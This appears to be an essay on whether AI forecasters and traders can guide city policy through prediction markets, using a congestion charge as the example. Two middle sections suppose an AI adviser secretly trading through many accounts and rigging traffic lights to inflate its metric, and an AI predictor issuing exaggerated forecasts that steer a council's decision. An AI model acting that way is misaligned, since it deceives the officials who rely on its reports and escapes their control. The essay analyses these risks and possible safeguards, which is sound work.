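*How AI Will Save Prediction Markets* adds that a sponsor can make AI agents trade on dull questions, give them confidential data and ask them for their reasons. Asking for reasons would partly answer the complaint that a price comes without them. One reader of the essay runs an AI agent on Manifold for about $10 a week in computing and estimates that its winnings roughly cover this. When the owner asked where its profits came from, the agent mostly credited close reading of the rules for settling each bet. An agent's explanation of its own profits is weak evidence,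 but if this one is accurate, the agent's skill has little to do with predicting how drivers will respond to a charge.

In the best-documented trial of AI traders, *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave six AI models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade from January to March 2026. On Kalshi, where every model chose from the same 29 series of markets, all six lost between 16.0 and 30.8 per cent. On Polymarket, where they could search for markets themselves and traded for only the last month, they lost an average of 1.1 per cent. Models that did more research did no better.

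A model can forecast well and still lose money, since a trader also has to find mispriced contracts and decide how much to stake. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) replayed trades with the same forecasts but different rules for choosing and sizing bets, and the rules made a material difference, though the sample was modest. Developers have also since replaced the models used in the trial with stronger ones. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* relays company founders' accounts of large AI trading profits on Kalshi. These accounts are less reliable than a published trial because founders have little reason to advertise losses.

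### From predicting events to predicting effects

Most contest questions are about what will happen, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver. A policy market requires predictions of what will happen if the council does something, and skill at the first kind of question may not carry over to the second. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* found that even on ordinary questions, language models' accuracy varied widely by subject, and that giving them news sometimes made them rely on rumours.

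*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when staff at the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, as if they had misunderstood the idea. The staff expect gradual improvement. They think current systems are still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, but weren't willing to guess how they compare with an average smart person.

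AI systems may have an advantage in dealing with confounders. Covering every combination of ten yes-or-no confounders would take 1,024 separate markets, but Alexander points out that an AI system can forecast them all with some extra computing. If W is still higher with the charge when the economy, fuel prices and other confounders are the same in both branches, the difference is closer to a causal effect.

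This corrects only for the confounders on the list, and at most one of the 1,024 forecasts can be checked against a real outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI systems on the computer game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes. A city is more complicated than a game, but the test should show whether a system that is good at conditional forecasts is also good at causal ones.

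Experiments offer a more realistic test, because random assignment lets researchers measure the effect itself. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026) gave AI models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised, and compared the models' forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts about 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations of the outcome, the usual unit for comparing effects measured on different scales. Predicting the average effect from the other papers gave a median error of 0.082.

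These are good results, but the errors are large compared with the effects. On the questions where Vivalt could subtract the studies' sampling noise, the typical effect was about 0.20 standard deviations and the model's typical error was about 0.12 (both root mean squares). Such forecasts can distinguish a strong policy from a useless one, but not two policies of similar strength. The benchmarks were also simple averages, so the study doesn't show whether the models beat human experts.

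Vivalt found that the models also gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time did so 75 to 83 per cent of the time. However, the studies all had detailed plans, and those with longer plans were generally easier to forecast. The effects of a charge that changes where people live and shop over five years are harder to forecast than the results of most of these experiments.

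A model may also base its predicted effect on the setting more than on the policy. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) tests for this in medicine by replacing the drug in a trial's description with an unrelated one, such as the allergy drug loratadine in a heart trial. The large model's predicted effects shrank, as they should. In placebo-controlled trials, the change met one of the two standards set in advance and missed the other, so the setting still accounted for part of the prediction. A council could run the same check on its AI adviser in minutes. If the adviser still forecasts a W of 0.62 after the council replaces the congestion charge in the description with new paint for the bus shelters, the council should ignore the forecast.

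Better forecasts don't guarantee better decisions either. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) combines AI predictions with forecasts from other sources, and cautions that its improvements are in accuracy, not in the quality of the decisions people make with the forecasts.

### When traders share the adviser's errors

The most serious objection to an AI-run market is that its traders may make the same mistakes as the adviser. Averaging many forecasts removes errors that differ from one forecaster to the next and leaves the errors they share. If n traders are equally accurate and the correlation between any two traders' errors is r, their average is only as accurate as the average of

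n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent traders. When r is 0, a hundred traders count as a hundred. When r is 0.8, they count as 1.25.

Copies of a single model are probably worse than that. When Vivalt ran GPT-6 Astra a second time on the same questions, its forecasts changed by an average of 0.011 standard deviations, while its average error was 0.098. A second run therefore repeats nearly all of the first run's error. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (2025) found that an older system had close to zero accuracy on 18 per cent of the conclusions it tried to predict. Random guesses would sometimes be right, so on those conclusions a majority vote over repeated runs would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

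Models from different companies should differ more, but they learn from much of the same text. Adding more bots doesn't necessarily help. In the Metaculus contest, a team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, far worse than the team of the ten best bots. A market can in principle favor the best forecasters, as Metaculus did when it picked the top ten, because good traders gain money and influence and bad traders lose them. But this takes many settled bets, and a market that settles after five years produces very few.

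Suppose the AI adviser assumes that car drivers will switch to buses, and forecasts that W will be 0.62. AI traders that run on the same model make the same assumption, so the price settles at 0.62, and the council takes the match as independent confirmation. A manager at the bus company knows that it can't hire enough bus drivers, and expects W to be 0.57. She sells adopted contracts, but if the AI traders have more money than she does and don't revise their forecast in response to her sales, they buy everything she offers and the price hardly moves.

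The council could seek disagreement directly by reserving part of the subsidy for people with local knowledge, or by requiring traders to declare which model they use and giving less weight to each additional trader who uses the same one. Declarations would be hard to verify, and requiring them would lose the advantage Hanson sees in not asking who is trading.

A market of weaker or very different traders has the opposite problem, because most people cannot find a mistake in a memo that rests on a simulation of every journey in the city. They can still bet on the adviser's record. If its last twenty memos overestimated W by an average of 0.03, traders will expect a lower W than this one predicts, even if they don't understand it. That corrects for consistent optimism, but not for a new mistake or a deliberate flaw in one plan. The traders best able to follow the simulation are probably AI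 systems much like the one that wrote the memo.

### An adviser with something to gain

An adviser that can trade has a stake in the price, and an AI adviser could trade through thousands of accounts. If its developer rewards it when clients accept its recommendations, the adviser may find it worth losing some money to raise the adopted price. Like a lobby that wants the charge, it could also sell rejected contracts at almost no cost.

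The system may also be able to change the outcome. Suppose the city lets it control the traffic lights. An adviser that holds 100,000 adopted contracts gains $1,000 for every 0.01 it adds to W, and it could raise W by favouring the roads where the statistics office measures travel times. The council can bar the adviser and its developer from trading, and give control of the traffic lights to a different system. Enforcing the trading ban requires knowing who owns each account, so a market that admits anyone is again harder to protect.

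An honest adviser can still recommend a plan that raises W by more than it benefits the city. Human officials may draft ten versions of a policy, but an AI system can draft a thousand and recommend the one with the highest predicted W. Suppose a plan's effect on W is its real benefit plus a measurement error, and that these are unrelated and each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest-scoring of ten plans will then raise W by about 0.044 more than the average plan, and the highest-scoring of a thousand by about 0.092. On average, half of each gain is measurement error.

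The longer search still helps the city in this example, because the real benefit doubles along with the error. But if the errors vary twice as much as the benefits, four-fifths of the apparent gain is error. Traders cannot help in either case, because those who forecast W well will confirm the adviser's figure, including its error.

### Asking predictors directly

If AI systems supply most of the forecasts, a council might skip the market and ask the systems for conditional forecasts. The council would then have to consider how the systems' developers reward accuracy, because a forecast can change the outcome it predicts.

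Suppose the memo gives a probability p that a large department store will leave the city centre. The store's owners read it, and the more likely departure looks, the keener they are to go, so the true chance is 0.3 + 0.5p. Only one forecast is consistent with its own effect: if the memo puts the chance at 60 per cent, it is 60 per cent. Now suppose that the developer trains the system to minimise the squared error, (p − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the store leaves and 0 if it stays. The expected penalty works out at

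0.3 − 0.1p.

The accurate forecast of 0.60 has an expected penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 1 has an expected penalty of only 0.20, even though the true chance is then 80 per cent. The scoring rule therefore rewards the system for an exaggerated forecast that helps drive the store away.

Conditional forecasts deal with one form of this problem. If the system forecasts W separately for each option, it no longer has to anticipate which option the council will choose. But its forecasts still affect the choice, and a system trained for accuracy has the same reason as Oesterheld and Conitzer's expert to favour options that are easy to predict. If W is harder to predict with the charge than without it, the system can avoid the larger penalty by claiming that the charge would be a disaster, so that the council rejects it.

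AI safety researchers have proposed removing this incentive by training two predictors against each other in a zero-sum game. Both forecast W for every option, the council picks an option, and each predictor's reward is the other's penalty minus its own. A choice that makes W harder to predict raises both penalties equally, so neither predictor gains by steering the council away from it.

The council also needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose both predictors have evidence that W will average 0.62 with the charge and 0.58 without it, but the first reports 0.50 for the charge. If the council averages the two reports, it gets 0.56, rejects the charge and never tests the false report. Under the proposal, the council believes the more optimistic forecast for each option. It therefore believes 0.62 and adopts the charge, and the first predictor loses (0.62 − 0.50)², or 0.0144, on average. If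 the first predictor had instead claimed 0.70 for doing nothing, the council would have rejected the charge and the predictor would have lost the same amount, (0.70 − 0.58)².

With this rule, the council learns which option is best and gets an honest forecast of that option's results, without a lottery. It doesn't get reliable forecasts for the other options, though neither predictor gains by lying about them. Rubi Hudson tested the approach in a toy environment in *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024). Zero-sum training made the forecasts more accurate, improved the decision maker's choices and could remove manipulative behavior that the predictors had already learned.

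The proof assumes that the two predictors have the same information and aim only to maximize their scores. If their information differs, believing the more optimistic one can be a mistake. A predictor that wrongly forecasts 0.65 without the charge will lose points, but only after the council has turned down the better option. Two copies of one model have nearly the same information, but they also share errors. If both wrongly forecast 0.62, both score zero, and the council can't detect the error from the scores. Training on many past cases could reduce such errors, but few cities have adopted similar policies and measured the results for five years.

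A simpler scheme divides the work between two predictors. One recommends an option and earns a reward in proportion to W. The other forecasts the result of that option and earns a reward for accuracy. Neither can gain by misleading the council, even if their information differs. With the zero-sum scheme, nobody has to define a measure of success before training, because people can read the forecasts and choose the future they prefer, but this advantage matters little to a council that has already defined W. Choosing between forecasts is also risky, because a full forecast of a city's future is long and complicated, and predictors may learn to find options whose forecasts look good to a reader. People are probably better at judging one actual outcome than a long list of possible ones.

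### Pilots, panels and reviewers

A trial would test the memo's most testable claim better than any forecast. The city could run the charge in 20 of 40 weeks, chosen by public draw. If traffic normally varies by about 5 per cent from week to week, and one week's variation doesn't depend on the last, the trial would measure the effect on traffic to within about 3 percentage points, easily enough to distinguish a 15 per cent fall from a 5 per cent one. Because the weeks are chosen at random, the economy can't explain the difference, and the traffic counts would reveal an error even if every AI model shared it.

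A pilot like this cannot show what happens when people change jobs, move house or buy a different car, so it cannot settle the five-year forecast of W. It also requires cameras and a payment system, and the public has to be patient.

The city could combine the pilot with a market. Contracts on average traffic in the charged weeks and in the uncharged weeks would both pay out within a year, so the exchange would refund nothing and a lobby couldn't distort either price for free. If the pilot is going ahead anyway, the prices add little information. They are more useful for choosing which of fifty proposals to pilot. AI forecasts could also help with that choice, and Vivalt suggests concentrating research where the models are least certain and an answer could change a decision.

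A forecasting panel can answer most of the questions a market can, without having to issue refunds or comply with gambling law. Alexander estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. One reader of *How AI Will Save Prediction Markets* suggests asking five AI systems a couple of times and taking the median, which would cost very little. In the replication trial, an unpaid survey did almost as well as the market, so there is no strong reason to expect a small market to beat a good panel.

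The market's main advantage over a panel is that it can attract people nobody thought to ask, like the manager at the bus company. A reply to the essay's readers makes this point and compares a real-money market to a public bounty for information that is hard to get. Another reader objects that the same bounty pays officials to leak secrets, or to make a project fail after betting against it. For a congestion charge, the council could get much of the benefit by asking the bus company.

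Panels can also consider rare disasters, where prices are least useful. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes that an outside body run several AI forecasters with read-only access to the code and research notes of leading AI companies. Each would estimate the chance of events such as a biological disaster if a company deployed its system, and the estimates would trigger regulation. This avoids having to find traders for a contract that will almost certainly pay nothing. But it doesn't produce a track record for judging the forecasters, because the disasters are rare and successful regulation prevents them. Forecasters that use similar models could also all underestimate the same danger.

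Expert review is the only one of these checks that covers the whole memo. A reviewer can object that the formula for W omits noise, propose cheaper buses, send an engineer to look at the bridge and question whether poorer drivers should bear the cost. At $50 an hour, two weeks of a transport economist's time costs $4,000, while the city might have to risk $84,000 to attract human research through a market. Reviewers don't lose money when they are wrong, but they have to give reasons that the council can dispute. The council should find out how reviewers worked, because one who has the same AI system draft the review may repeat the adviser's mistakes.
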